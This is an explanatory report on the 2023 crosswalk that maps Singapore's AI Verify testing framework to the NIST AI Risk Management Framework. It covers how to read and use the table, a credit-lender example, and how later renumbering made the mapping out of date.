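# The crosswalk between Singapore's AI Verify and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

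## The two frameworks and the agreement to map them

In October 2023 Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk, a table that links two voluntary frameworks for the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Singapore's is the AI Verify testing framework, a checklist from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that develops and regulates the country's digital and media industries. The American one is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. For each element of one framework, the crosswalk lists the related elements of the other, so a company that has worked through one can see how much of that work also applies to the other.

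The crosswalk (NIST, 2023) is a three-page, two-column table that lists the 19 categories of the AI RMF on the left and the numbers of the related AI Verify items on the right. It has no introduction and does not explain how the officials chose the pairs. It is dated 12 October 2023, the day the two governments held their first Dialogue on Critical and Emerging Technologies in Washington. Singapore's announcement followed on 13 October. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page, which lists such tables, gives the date as 10 October, so the date printed on the table is the better one to cite.

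### AI Verify

AI Verify grew out of an effort to turn ethical principles into things a company could check. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework, a guide to deploying AI responsibly, in 2019. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), IMDA's partner in the project, first outlined a testing framework in *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021). An MVP, or "minimum viable product", is a first version with just enough features for early users to try. The commission chose 12 principles from other prominent frameworks, including those of the European Union and the OECD. Later versions have 11 because they treat repeatability and reproducibility as one principle.

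According to *AI Verify*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, the European Commission's first steps towards an AI law in 2020 influenced thinking in Singapore. The PDPC kept to its voluntary approach but expected heavier oversight of AI and a growing need for different countries' rules to work together.

Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, launched AI Verify as a pilot at the World Economic Forum in Davos in May 2022. The pilot had checks for only eight principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, robustness, fairness, accountability, and human agency and oversight. Checks for security, data governance, and "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being" came later. By the end of 2023 the official slide deck *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* reported more than 80 process checks across all 11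 principles. In June 2023 IMDA released the framework and its software as open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop them with industry. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) listed the foundation's leading members as IMDA, Aicadium (an AI centre belonging to the state investor Temasek), IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce.

The framework runs in a chain from principle to outcome to process to evidence, and one example from the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is enough to show how. The principle is transparency. The outcome is that, where possible, users and other affected people can learn what they need to know about the AI system, such as its purpose, limits and risks. The process is a step towards that outcome: the company designs an in-house policy on how it communicates with consumers. The evidence is the policy document.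 Each numbered process is one process check, which the company answers with yes, no or not applicable and backs with the evidence. (The foundation revised the framework in May 2025 to cover generative AI, but the chain works the same way.)

A company can do all this itself or bring in an outside tester. Either way, there is "no pass or fail", as AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) puts it. The launch announcement from MDDI (the current name of Teo's ministry), *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), adds that testing does not guarantee a system free of risk or bias. The lack of a pass mark was partly unavoidable. The 2021 outline had a place for thresholds, meaning acceptable values for each measurement, but the PDPC noted that these often did not exist for such a young technology, and the pilot launched without any.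 The company gets a documented account of its own practice, which it can show to customers, partners or regulators.

The AI Verify toolkit is separate from the framework, although people often call both "AI Verify". Companies run the software on their own premises, so their models and data stay there. It records the answers to the checklist and runs technical tests, but only for fairness, explainability and robustness. The tests use open-source libraries such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. In 2023 the toolkit could test common classification and regression models, such as those that sort loan applicants or predict a price, but not generative AI.

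### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress instructed NIST to write its framework. NIST published it in January 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. It is voluntary, and NIST intended it for organisations of any size in any sector.

The NIST framework's core has four functions, divided into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture of the whole organisation. Under Map, the organisation identifies what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it might affect. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks its risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them and finds the resources. Govern has six categories, Map has five, and Measure and Manage have four each.

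Nearly all of these describe an outcome that an organisation should reach. Measure 2, for instance, is that "AI systems are evaluated for trustworthy characteristics". One of its 13 subcategories, Measure 2.11, is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. Measure 2.11 does not specify which measure of fairness to use, or how large a gap between groups is too large. NIST left this open on purpose, because the framework sets no risk tolerance and each organisation has to decide how much risk it will bear, within applicable law. Organisations may also use only some of the categories, and NIST wrote that the actions in the core "do not constitute a checklist". NIST offers more concrete suggestions in an online companion, the Playbook, which is also voluntary.

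### Why the two do not match one to one

AI Verify is a checklist and the AI RMF explicitly is not, but they can still be mapped to each other because they deal with much the same work. Both cover fairness, safety, security, transparency, accountability and the role of human overseers. The mapping is difficult because IMDA grouped this work by principle, while NIST grouped it by stage of risk management.

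The Singapore slide deck lists several of AI Verify's process checks for fairness, which have the company test for bias throughout the system's life, set a strategy for choosing fairness metrics, and define which personal attributes count as sensitive. All of these relate to Measure 2.11, but choosing metrics also falls under Measure 1, and testing over time fits equally well under Measure 3, which covers tracking risks. The checks for one principle therefore fall under several NIST categories, and each category includes checks from several principles. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* gives an example from the finished table, where a single accountability check, 9.1.1, appears under both Govern 4 and Govern 5.

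A further mismatch matters more to users. A "yes" on a process check means that the company did a particular thing and has a document to prove it, but an AI RMF outcome is often broader than any document. Govern 2.1, for example, calls for roles and lines of communication for AI risk to be documented and also "clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". An organisation chart is decent evidence that they are documented but weak evidence that they are clear to staff. An entry in the crosswalk therefore means that a check is relevant to a category, not that passing the check achieves the category's outcomes.

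The mapping does not cover AI Verify's technical tests. NIST has no testing software for the AI RMF, so there was nothing to map them to, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The test results can still serve as evidence.

### How the mapping came about

The two frameworks were developed at almost the same time. NIST released a first draft of the AI RMF in March 2022 and a second in August, and AI Verify was launched in May. The Future of Privacy Forum, citing unnamed insiders, reports that NIST was organising public working groups on its framework at the time of the launch, and that IMDA and NIST began working together then. The intention to map the frameworks may be slightly older, since Singapore's announcement of May 2022 already mentioned that IMDA was working with the US Department of Commerce on "interoperable AI governance frameworks". *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through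 transparency*, an article about the launch on the OECD's AI policy site, also listed mapping to established frameworks among the pilot's goals. The work continued under the Partnership for Growth and Innovation, an existing economic programme of the two governments, and finished nine months after NIST published the final AI RMF.

The crosswalk was a small item in a joint statement, *U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which also covers quantum computing, biotechnology, supply chains and defence. The two governments welcomed the crosswalk and said they intended to set up a bilateral AI Governance Group to exchange information and advance shared principles.

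MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) gives the fullest statement of the crosswalk's purpose. The ministry expected it to give companies "greater clarity to meet the requirements within both frameworks", reduce compliance costs, and make it easier to deploy AI. The AI Verify Foundation said more specifically that companies would be able to use AI Verify to reach the desired outcomes of both frameworks. Although the ministry refers to "requirements" and compliance, neither government obliges anyone to use either framework, so the costs apply only to companies that have chosen to follow both or whose customers expect them to. Neither government estimated the savings, and this report later considers whether costs fell.

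MDDI also called the crosswalk the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another government. NIST had already published mappings in January 2023, on the day the AI RMF came out, including one that related the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the OECD's recommendation on AI and the EU's proposed AI Act. Those mappings were NIST's own interpretations of other organizations' documents. The body that wrote AI Verify took part in the Singapore crosswalk, which is a good reason to give its pairings more weight.

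Alongside the Dialogue, Teo and Don Graves, the US deputy secretary of commerce, chaired a business roundtable with 13 participants. The American participants were Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Splunk. The Singaporean participants were the AI Verify Foundation, AvePoint, CorgiAI, Grab, Nium, Resaro.ai and ST Engineering. The participants agreed that governments should cooperate to reduce the fragmentation of AI frameworks and make them more interoperable. This is some evidence that large companies wanted such cooperation, but the group was hardly independent. IMDA had set up the AI Verify Foundation, and Google, IBM and Meta were already members of it. Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business had also tried out or commented on the pilot in 2022.

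### Crosswalk, shared standard and mutual recognition

MDDI's announcement opens with the claim that the two countries "have made their AI Governance frameworks interoperable". Interoperability is the degree to which work done under one framework can be reused under another. A crosswalk is the least demanding of several ways to achieve some of it. It is easily mistaken for a shared standard, where both sides use the same text, or for mutual recognition, where one authority accepts another's assessment or label as meeting its own requirement.

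Suppose a Singapore company has completed the AI Verify checklist for a credit-scoring model, and an American bank will buy the model only from a supplier that follows the AI RMF.

With the crosswalk, the company can skip most of the work of comparing the two frameworks. It looks up each NIST category, finds the related process checks and pulls out the documents it already has. It still has to judge whether those documents are enough for each outcome and do whatever is missing. The bank may still find the result unconvincing. NIST warns on its list of crosswalks that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

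A shared standard would let the company skip the second framework. For example, if the company followed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, at home and the bank asked for the same standard, there would be only one set of requirements. The bank could still insist on sending its own auditor. Singapore is also pursuing shared standards. In April 2026, it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

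Under mutual recognition, the company could skip the second assessment even if the two countries' requirements differed, because the American authority would have agreed in advance to accept the Singaporean result. In 2023 there was no such result to accept, because AI Verify produced a report without a pass mark and NIST had set no threshold for such a report to meet. The October 2023 package came closest to mutual recognition in the White House's *Upgrading the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Technology Partnership* (2023), in which the two governments undertook to explore "reciprocal certification programs" for AI professionals rather than for AI systems.

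## How to read and use the 2023 table

The 2023 table is only an index, and the reader has to do the rest.

A company finds the NIST category that a customer has asked about, notes the AI Verify numbers beside it, and looks up what they refer to. The quickest place to look is the Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* of January 2024, which prints the wording of the items next to each NIST category. The *Annex* also uses the right edition of AI Verify. The numbering changed in 2025, so a 2023 number may refer to a different check in the current framework.

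The company then collects the evidence for each item. The annex omits this evidence, but a completed checklist should point to it. Items answered "not applicable" have no evidence to point to. AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, a guide to the toolkit, defines that answer as meaning the item is not relevant to the use case. A company that buys its model, for example, can't reproduce the training process (Reproducibility 3.7) and may reasonably answer "not applicable". The table still lists the item under Map 2 and Map 3, so the company should explain to an American reader why it has no evidence for it.

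Finally, the company compares its evidence with the subcategories in the AI RMF itself. This step is easy to skip, but it is the one that shows what is missing. The 2023 table stops at the categories, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* describes it as listing subcategories too.

### Reading the numbers

A two-part number, such as Accountability 9.1, refers to an outcome and every process under it, while a three-part number, such as 9.1.1, refers to a single process. The officials used three-part numbers where only some of an outcome's processes were relevant to a category.

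Accountability 9.1, for example, is about clear roles and responsibilities for the use of AI. All of it appears under Govern 2, which covers accountability structures. Govern 3, on workforce diversity, has only 9.1.2, a governance committee drawn from several departments. Govern 4, on risk culture, has only 9.1.1, adapting the company's existing reporting lines and procedures. A dash marks a range, so "Safety 4.1-4.6" means all six safety outcomes. Where an outcome has a single process, as Data Governance 8.3 does, the long and short forms mean the same thing.

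The mapping is many-to-many, and some items turn up again and again. Fairness 7.2, on testing for bias throughout a system's life, appears in 10 of the 19 rows if ranges count. This is convenient for the company, which can write one bias-testing procedure and cite it ten times. It can also make thin evidence look thick, and a customer would do better to count the documents than the entries. AI Verify adds some repetition of its own, because Reproducibility 3.2.1 and Data Governance 8.1.1 are the same check on data quality, word for word. (Measure 4 also has Accountability 9.1.2 twice, apparently by mistake.)

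The long rows are the hardest to use. The row for Measure 2 draws on all 11 AI Verify principles, but the table does not pair any item with any of the 13 subcategories. The user has to work out that the fairness items belong with Measure 2.11, the explainability item with Measure 2.9, and so on.

The table also maps in only one direction, from NIST to AI Verify. An American company that has followed the AI RMF and now wants to complete AI Verify must search the right-hand column for each item. Some are hard to find, such as Accountability 9.2, on making a system auditable, which appears only within a range under Measure 2. Security 5.2 is missing from the table (NIST, 2023).

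### A lender answers a question about third-party risk

Suppose a Singapore lender scores applicants with a credit model bought from a vendor. A US client, perhaps a bank that funds some of the loans, asks for evidence on Manage 3, which covers AI risks and benefits from third parties. The Manage 3 row is one of the shortest in the table and lists Transparency 1.1, Reproducibility 3.13, Data Governance 8.1-8.3 and Accountability 9.5.

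The 2025 edition of the framework from the AI Verify Foundation keeps these outcomes, some under new numbers, and describes the evidence for each. The lender's file might look like this:

| AI Verify item (2023 number) | What the lender can provide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1: tell users how the company uses their personal data | A privacy policy that discloses the involvement of third parties | Almost everything about the model itself |
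| Reproducibility 3.13: assess the vendor's claim on accuracy | Results from running the model on the lender's own test set | How the model performs after the test |
| Data Governance 8.1-8.3: data quality, lineage and compliance | Quality checks, a record of where the data came from, and a legal assessment | The vendor's training data, unless the vendor shares its records |
| Accountability 9.5: assess the suitability and limits of a third-party "black box" model | A memo on why the lender needs the model, how the vendor built and tested it, and where it performs badly | Later versions of the model |

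A reader still learns little about how good the model is from a "yes" on these items. If the vendor advertises 90% accuracy, the lender can answer "yes" to Reproducibility 3.13 whether its own test finds 90% or 82%, because it has assessed the claim either way. The client should therefore ask for the test results as well as the completed checklist.

The lender then turns to the two NIST subcategories. Under Manage 3.1, an organisation regularly monitors the risks and benefits of third-party resources, and applies and documents controls. Under Manage 3.2, it includes the pre-trained models it used for development in the system's regular monitoring and maintenance. The lender's file is good evidence that it examined the model before relying on it. But both subcategories are largely about ongoing monitoring, and the file contains little evidence of that apart from the checks on data quality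 over time.

Part of this gap comes from the table, because the officials put AI Verify's items on monitoring in other rows. Under Reproducibility 3.14, the company checks a live model for drift and compares its accuracy with real outcomes. Under Human Agency and Oversight 10.4.1, it reviews the model at regular intervals or after a substantial change. Both items are under Measure 3, not Manage 3. If the lender has done this work for the bought-in model, it should add the records to its file, even though the Manage 3 row doesn't list these items.

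The rest of the gap is real, because the lender still needs a way to learn that the vendor has changed the model, a contract that assigns responsibility when something fails, and a plan for doing without the vendor. The 2025 edition covers much of this in a check on contracts, contingency plans and the monitoring of third-party systems, but a lender working from the 2023 items has to write its own. The most useful thing it can send the client is a short cover note that states, separately for Manage 3.1 and Manage 3.2, which documents apply, when the lender produced them and what it has not done.

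### Using the technical tests

The table has no links for AI Verify's technical tests because NIST has no testing software. This explains less well why the table also leaves out the test results, which the officials could have listed as evidence for the relevant categories.

The results are useful there. The Future of Privacy Forum gives two examples. For Measure 2.9, on explaining a model, NIST suggests methods such as "feature importance", and AI Verify's explainability test shows how much each input contributed to the output. The lender could use this test to show whether income or length of employment counted for more. For Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, NIST suggests comparing a system's performance across groups and names several metrics, which AI Verify's fairness test can help calculate.

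In an invented example, the credit model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 450 of 1,000 in another. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the statistical parity difference, one of the metrics NIST suggests, is 15 percentage points. The lender can give the client this figure unchanged.

Another metric can make the same decisions look quite different. Suppose that 700 people in the first group and 525 in the second would have repaid a loan, and that the model approved 560 and 420 of them. It then approved 80% of the good payers in each group. The equal opportunity difference, also among NIST's suggestions, is zero. (A real lender would have to estimate this, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

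Evidence carries over from one framework to the other, but a verdict doesn't, because neither framework sets a threshold. The lender might accept a gap of 15 points and the client might reject it, and both could be following their frameworks correctly. The lender's strategy for choosing metrics (Fairness 7.3) at least gives the client some reasons to examine.

### The items that were still in development

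Six rows of the table cite "Organisational Considerations", numbered 12.1 to 12.6, which looks like a twelfth group alongside AI Verify's 11 principles. The Future of Privacy Forum marked all six items "[In development]" in its annex, three months after the two governments had published the table. The toolkit guide has 85 checks under the 11 principles and no such group, so a company that followed these six references had no checks to fill in.

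Later documents give a good idea of what the items were for. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (June 2024), which maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, cited five of the six items and a new item, 12.7, on AI policy. The 2025 edition of AI Verify has no group 12, but some of its outcomes under Accountability and Safety closely match the old items.

| 2023 item | NIST category in the 2023 table | ISO/IEC 42001 topic in the 2024 mapping | Probable place in the 2025 edition |
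|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | Govern 1: policies and processes | Resources for AI systems | Accountability 9.12: an inventory of AI systems and their resources |
| 12.2 | Map 1: context | Use of AI systems | Accountability 9.2: intended purposes and setting |
| 12.3 | Map 2: categorisation of the system | System life cycle | Safety 4.10: scientific integrity and testing |
| 12.4 | Map 5: impacts on people and society | System life cycle; internal organisation | Accountability 9.10: feedback from people who deploy or operate AI |
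| 12.5 | Measure 3: tracking risks over time | System life cycle | Safety 4.7: risks that are hard to measure |
| 12.6 | Manage 2: increasing benefits and reducing harm | None | Accountability 9.11: resources for managing risk, and alternatives to AI |

The last column is an inference, since the 2025 edition does not mention the old numbers, but the wording supports it. Accountability 9.2 and NIST's Map 1.1 both open with "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" and continue in much the same way. The other five also closely follow the wording of NIST subcategories, and each of those subcategories belongs to the category that cited the old item.

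So IMDA very probably wrote the six items to fill gaps that it found while comparing AI Verify with the AI RMF. If so, the mapping also improved AI Verify, but the table included items that AI Verify did not yet contain in October 2023, and the officials did not mark them as unfinished. Readers using these six rows should go straight to the NIST subcategories.

### What an entry means

NIST has guidance on making documents like the 2023 table. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) wrote *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* for cybersecurity and privacy, but they expect the approach to work for other subjects. The final version came out after the table, so it can be used to assess the table, but the officials were not bound by it. They could have known of the draft, however, which NIST released on 17 August 2023, about two months before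 the table's date.

The guidance describes several styles of mapping. A "concept crosswalk" records only that two items are related. A "supportive" mapping also records whether one item supports the other, means the same thing or contradicts it. A supporting item may be an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or something that has to come first. A "set theory" mapping records how much two items overlap, for instance whether they are equal, one contains the other or they only intersect.

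The 2023 table is a concept crosswalk, so it doesn't show whether an AI Verify item equals the NIST category, supports it or is only loosely related to it. In the lender's row, Accountability 9.5 looks integral, because a company can hardly manage the risk of a model it bought without asking what the model is suitable for. Reproducibility 3.13 is more like an example, since testing on the lender's own data is one of several ways to check a vendor.

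Other links are much looser. Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and one of its entries is Human Agency and Oversight 10.2.3, a mechanism for detecting inputs unlike the training data. There may be a connection, perhaps that people from under-represented groups show up as outliers. But a company that detects outliers very well and ignores diversity in its teams has made very little progress on Govern 3.

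The table's plain style is defensible, since Scarfone and colleagues consider it suitable for mappers with few resources and for sources with different kinds of content, such as a set of outcomes and a checklist. But they say it is particularly important to document who such a mapping is for and why those people would use it, because readers have no other context for the links. The table has no such documentation. Scarfone and colleagues also want mappers to consider how exhaustive the mapping will be, and recommend including only the strongest direct links, but entries like 10.2.3 suggest that the officials included weak links too.

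Another weakness of the table is its lack of detail. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a NIST catalogue that groups its security controls into 20 families. They write that mapping to the families is quicker than mapping to individual controls but generally less valuable to users. The officials made a similar trade-off by mapping to the framework's 19 categories instead of its 72 subcategories. A column giving the type of relationship, or a breakdown by subcategory, would help users more than extra pairs would.

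On its *Crosswalk Documents* page, NIST warns about incomplete coverage and says that a listing does not imply its endorsement of the other document. A listed crosswalk must map the AI RMF to something that is free online, reflect the AI RMF accurately and not advertise a product or service. NIST staff review submissions against these conditions, but the conditions do not cover whether the pairs are well chosen. The 2023 table has somewhat better standing because NIST itself is listed as the provider. Even so, the lender should not tell its client that NIST has approved AI Verify.

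West, Hubbard and Friedman also made an outside comparison for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy organisation, covering AI Verify, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 under NIST's four functions. They class all three as "micro-level operational frameworks", in contrast to broad statements such as the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 international declaration on AI safety. This supports the officials' premise that AI Verify and the AI RMF are close enough in purpose to map. But using NIST's functions as the common frame has the same drawback as the direction of the 2023 table, because anything in AI Verify without an obvious place in the AI RMF is easy to miss.

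West and colleagues also conclude that the frameworks complement each other, with guidance ranging from risk management to system testing and formal certification. The lender, for example, answered its client's question about risk management with a testing checklist. If the client wants an outside body to certify the lender, only ISO/IEC 42001 provides for that, and the certificate would cover the lender's management system, not its credit model.

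## Later mappings and keeping them current

The AI Verify Foundation published Singapore's next mapping, to ISO/IEC 42001, in June 2024, eight months after the NIST crosswalk. Slides on AI Verify from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023), the joint committee whose AI subcommittee is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, had already mentioned that the framework could extend to other standards.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Verify Foundation mapped the 38 controls in Annex A of the standard, which are specific measures such as keeping an AI policy or recording event logs. It sorted the controls into ten blocks and listed AI Verify items for each block, not for each control. One block, on the system life cycle, matches seven controls to 31 AI Verify outcomes. A company that needs evidence for event logs alone has to find the relevant item itself, and would probably settle on Reproducibility 3.6, which covers logging.

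The table leaves out the main clauses of the standard, which set the requirements for the management system as a whole. An auditor also tests these before a company gets its certificate. NIST hosts a mapping that Microsoft made between the AI RMF and a late draft of the standard. It links Govern 1.3, on deciding how much risk management a system needs, to the clauses on assessing and treating AI risk, for example, which Singapore's table omits. The AI Verify Foundation claims in its *Resource Library* that its mapping lets companies "practically demonstrate alignment" with the standard at modest cost. That is fair as long as readers don't take "alignment" to mean readiness for certification.

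This mapping probably changed AI Verify as well. The 2023 table cites no items numbered above Transparency 1.3 or Accountability 9.5, but the ISO table goes up to Transparency 1.5 and Accountability 9.8, which appear beside controls on communicating incidents and dealing with suppliers. The 2025 edition of AI Verify has outcomes on both subjects. As with the Organisational Considerations, IMDA seems to have found gaps while mapping and written new items to fill them.

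### The Generative AI Profile

In 2024 NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which supplements the AI RMF with suggested actions for managing generative AI risks. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (28 May 2025) maps these actions to AI Verify. The AI Verify Foundation released the matching edition of AI Verify the next day.

This is by far the most detailed of Singapore's mappings. It has 212 rows, one for each suggested action: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The 2023 table had 19 rows. Each reference is to a single process rather than a range, and 160 rows have only one reference, so a user can go from a NIST action to a document in a few minutes.

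It doesn't replace the 2023 table, because its actions fall under only 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. Like the 2023 table, it has no column for the type of match.

The row pairs GV-2.1-005 with Transparency 1.6.1. The NIST number means the fifth action under Govern 2.1, the subcategory on roles and lines of communication, and the action concerns protection for whistleblowers. On the Singapore side, the AI Verify Foundation gives three pieces of text:

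- The outcome is that "end users and other external parties" can report adverse impacts of the AI system to the company.
- The process is to have procedures for such reports, "including protection for whistleblowers".
- The evidence is documentation of how end users and other external parties can report adverse impacts.

The process matches the NIST action well, but the evidence doesn't mention whistleblowers. A company could answer "yes" because it has a complaints form on its website, even if it has no rule against dismissing an engineer who reports a danger. Neither the outcome nor the evidence mentions employees, who are the most likely whistleblowers. An American client who cares about GV-2.1-005 should ask for the whistleblower policy itself.

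### Coverage runs one way

IMDA started from the NIST actions and found an AI Verify process for each. This method can leave AI Verify processes out of the crosswalk, and it leaves out nearly half of them.

| AI Verify principle | Processes in the 2025 edition | Processes the crosswalk cites | References to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reproducibility | 12 | 0 | 0 |
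| Safety | 17 | 13 | 99 |
| Security | 14 | 13 | 31 |
| Robustness | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Fairness | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Data Governance | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Accountability | 16 | 9 | 69 |
| Human Agency and Oversight | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 58 | 274 |

A company that has carried out all 212 NIST actions therefore still has 54 AI Verify processes to check. These include all 12 under Reproducibility, although the framework marks ten of those as applying to generative AI.

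The company may have done some of this work already. For example, NIST's actions on tracking data and AI assets overlap with the records that Reproducibility calls for. The low count for human oversight is also partly due to how IMDA chose its pairs. The Profile lists five actions under Govern 3.2, the NIST subcategory on people's roles in overseeing AI. IMDA mapped four of them to Accountability 9.1.1, on general AI policy, and the fifth to a security risk assessment. It could reasonably have mapped some to Human Agency and Oversight 10.3.1, under which the company defines the human's role. So a missing reference is a reason to check a process, but doesn't prove that the company has neglected it.

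Going from AI Verify to NIST can also mislead, because a few processes are each mapped to many NIST actions. Accountability 9.10.1, on feedback from outside the development team, is mapped to 19 actions, so a "yes" on it is weak evidence for any particular one of them. Two processes on content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from and how it was changed) account for 31 of the 99 Safety references.

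Four rows also mistakenly cite Fairness 7.6.1 or 7.7.1, which the framework marks as applying only to traditional AI, although the whole crosswalk is about generative AI. A company working on a chatbot should still read 7.7.1, because Process 9.10.1 begins by referring to it.

### The Hiroshima Code, Japan and Korea

The AI Verify Foundation also lists four international mappings, including one to the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, the G7's voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. However, its resource library offers only the older NIST table and the ISO one. The code has 11 actions, which the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns into structured questions that companies can answer publicly. Until the Hiroshima table is as easy to find as the other two, a company that wants to report under the code is better off starting from those questions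 and picking out AI Verify evidence for each.

Japan took a different approach to its own mapping with NIST. It began with vocabulary. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, sets the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI beside the guiding principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, with the definitions in full, over six pages. The second crosswalk followed in September and compares concepts over 15 pages. (The dates on NIST's list are a day earlier than those given by AISI Japan (2024), the country's AI Safety Institute, presumably because of the time difference.)

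The Singapore crosswalk would have benefited from the first step. NIST groups robustness with accuracy under "valid and reliable", while AI Verify has a separate Robustness principle that includes its accuracy tests. A reader who matches the two frameworks by their headings will match them incorrectly, and a page of definitions would have prevented this.

The second Japanese crosswalk has a column of notable similarities and differences, which none of Singapore's published tables has. Some entries read "No differences noted", which NIST explains in a footnote means no major conceptual difference, though smaller ones may exist. The column would help a policy analyst more than Singapore's tables do, but a compliance officer who has to find a particular document would rather have the numbers in Singapore's tables.

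Korea's December 2024 crosswalk maps the AI RMF to the country's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI. NIST lists TTA, a Korean telecommunications standards body, as its provider and credits Japan's AI Safety Institute with the two Japanese crosswalks.

For Singapore, the provider column lists NIST for the 2023 table but IMDA for the 2025 one. AI Verify Foundation's *News* describes the 2025 table as released "in continued collaboration with US NIST", and NIST (2025) hosts a copy with the same rows. This is consistent with the listing, since a provider can have help. But the list doesn't show how much NIST contributed to the 2025 table, and a company should cite it as IMDA's.

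### How the 2023 table went out of date

The May 2025 revision renumbered much of AI Verify. Technical tests now come first under Explainability, Safety, Robustness and Fairness, so the older outcomes moved down one or two places. Under Reproducibility, IMDA removed two outcomes that duplicated Data Governance, and most of the rest moved up. Data Governance 8.1 to 8.4 kept their numbers.

Some of the old references no longer match any process, so users will notice the problem. Others now match a process about something else, and users may miss the error. The old wording in this table comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's annex.

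| 2023 reference | What it meant | What the number leads to now | Where the content is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.2.4 | Consult end users early | Nothing | Transparency 1.1.5 |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | Assess a vendor's claim on accuracy | Nothing | Reproducibility 3.12 |
| Reproducibility 3.14 | Monitor a live model | Nothing | Robustness 6.7.1 |
| Accountability 9.1.2 | Set up a governance committee | Nothing | Accountability 9.5.2 |
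| Reproducibility 3.11.1 | Compare data and results between training runs | Keep a record of how each model was deployed | Reproducibility 3.10.1 |
| Safety 4.1.1 | Assess how much the system matters to those affected | Test generative AI for harmful output | Safety 4.2.1 |
| Fairness 7.2 | Test for bias throughout the system's life | Test generative AI for harm to individuals or groups | Fairness 7.4 |
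| Accountability 9.3.1 | Control access to code and data | Choose suppliers | Accountability 9.6.1 |
| Accountability 9.4 | Keep oversight independent | Retire AI systems safely | Human Agency and Oversight 10.1 |
| Accountability 9.5 | Assess a third-party "black box" model | Set clear roles and responsibilities | Accountability 9.9 |

Fairness 7.2 is the most misleading reference, because the 2023 table cites it often and its new meaning is close enough to the old one to seem right. A lender with an ordinary credit model would find a process marked for generative AI only, and might conclude that it doesn't need to show any bias testing.

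The lender's row on third-party risk, Manage 3, shows the effect on a single request. Of its four references, only Data Governance 8.1-8.3 still works. Reproducibility 3.13 is visibly broken. Transparency 1.1 used to cover personal data and now covers general information about the system. Accountability 9.5 used to cover purchased models and now covers the company's internal structure.

Errors in ranges are harder to notice. "Safety 4.1-4.6" used to include residual risk, the risk that remains after a company has done what it can, but that outcome is now 4.7. Inclusive growth 11.1 once covered individuals, society and the environment. It now covers only the environment, and individuals and society have moved to 11.2.

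The ISO table has the same problem because it also uses the old numbers. Three of its ten blocks cite only the old Organisational Considerations. Judging by the wording, item 12.7, on AI policy, is probably now Accountability 9.1.

No corrected version of the 2023 table appears to have been published. By December 2026 the foundation had announced none on its news page, and in August its resource library still offered both older tables without a warning about the numbers. A warning could be as simple as the one on NIST's list, which marks an old crosswalk to another standard, ISO/IEC 23894, as superseded and includes the revised one from August 2025. NIST's list has no such mark on Singapore's 2023 table.

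Both of Japan's crosswalks also predate version 1.1 of its guidelines, which was issued in March 2025, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025). A comparison of concepts should need less updating after a revision than a list of numbers, though someone still has to check whether the concepts changed.

Even a correct revision date may not identify a single version of the text. In November 2026 the AI Verify Foundation still gave 29 May 2025 as the date of the latest revision, but the checklist on its web page had 106 checks and the PDF had 112. The page probably omits the processes that apply only to traditional AI. That would account exactly for its lower counts under Explainability, Reproducibility and Fairness, but not for its higher count under Transparency, which has 15 checks on the page and 13 in the PDF.

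Before relying on any of these mappings, a company can check it as follows:

1. Find the date of the mapping and the edition of each framework that it uses. Any AI Verify mapping from before May 2025 uses the old numbers. A quick test is to look for Transparency 1.2.4, which doesn't exist in the 2025 PDF.
2. Look up the old wording of each reference. For the 2023 table, the Future of Privacy Forum's annex has it.
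3. Search the current edition for that wording, not for the number, and write down the new number. Check both ends of every range.
4. Check whether the process applies to traditional AI, generative AI or both.
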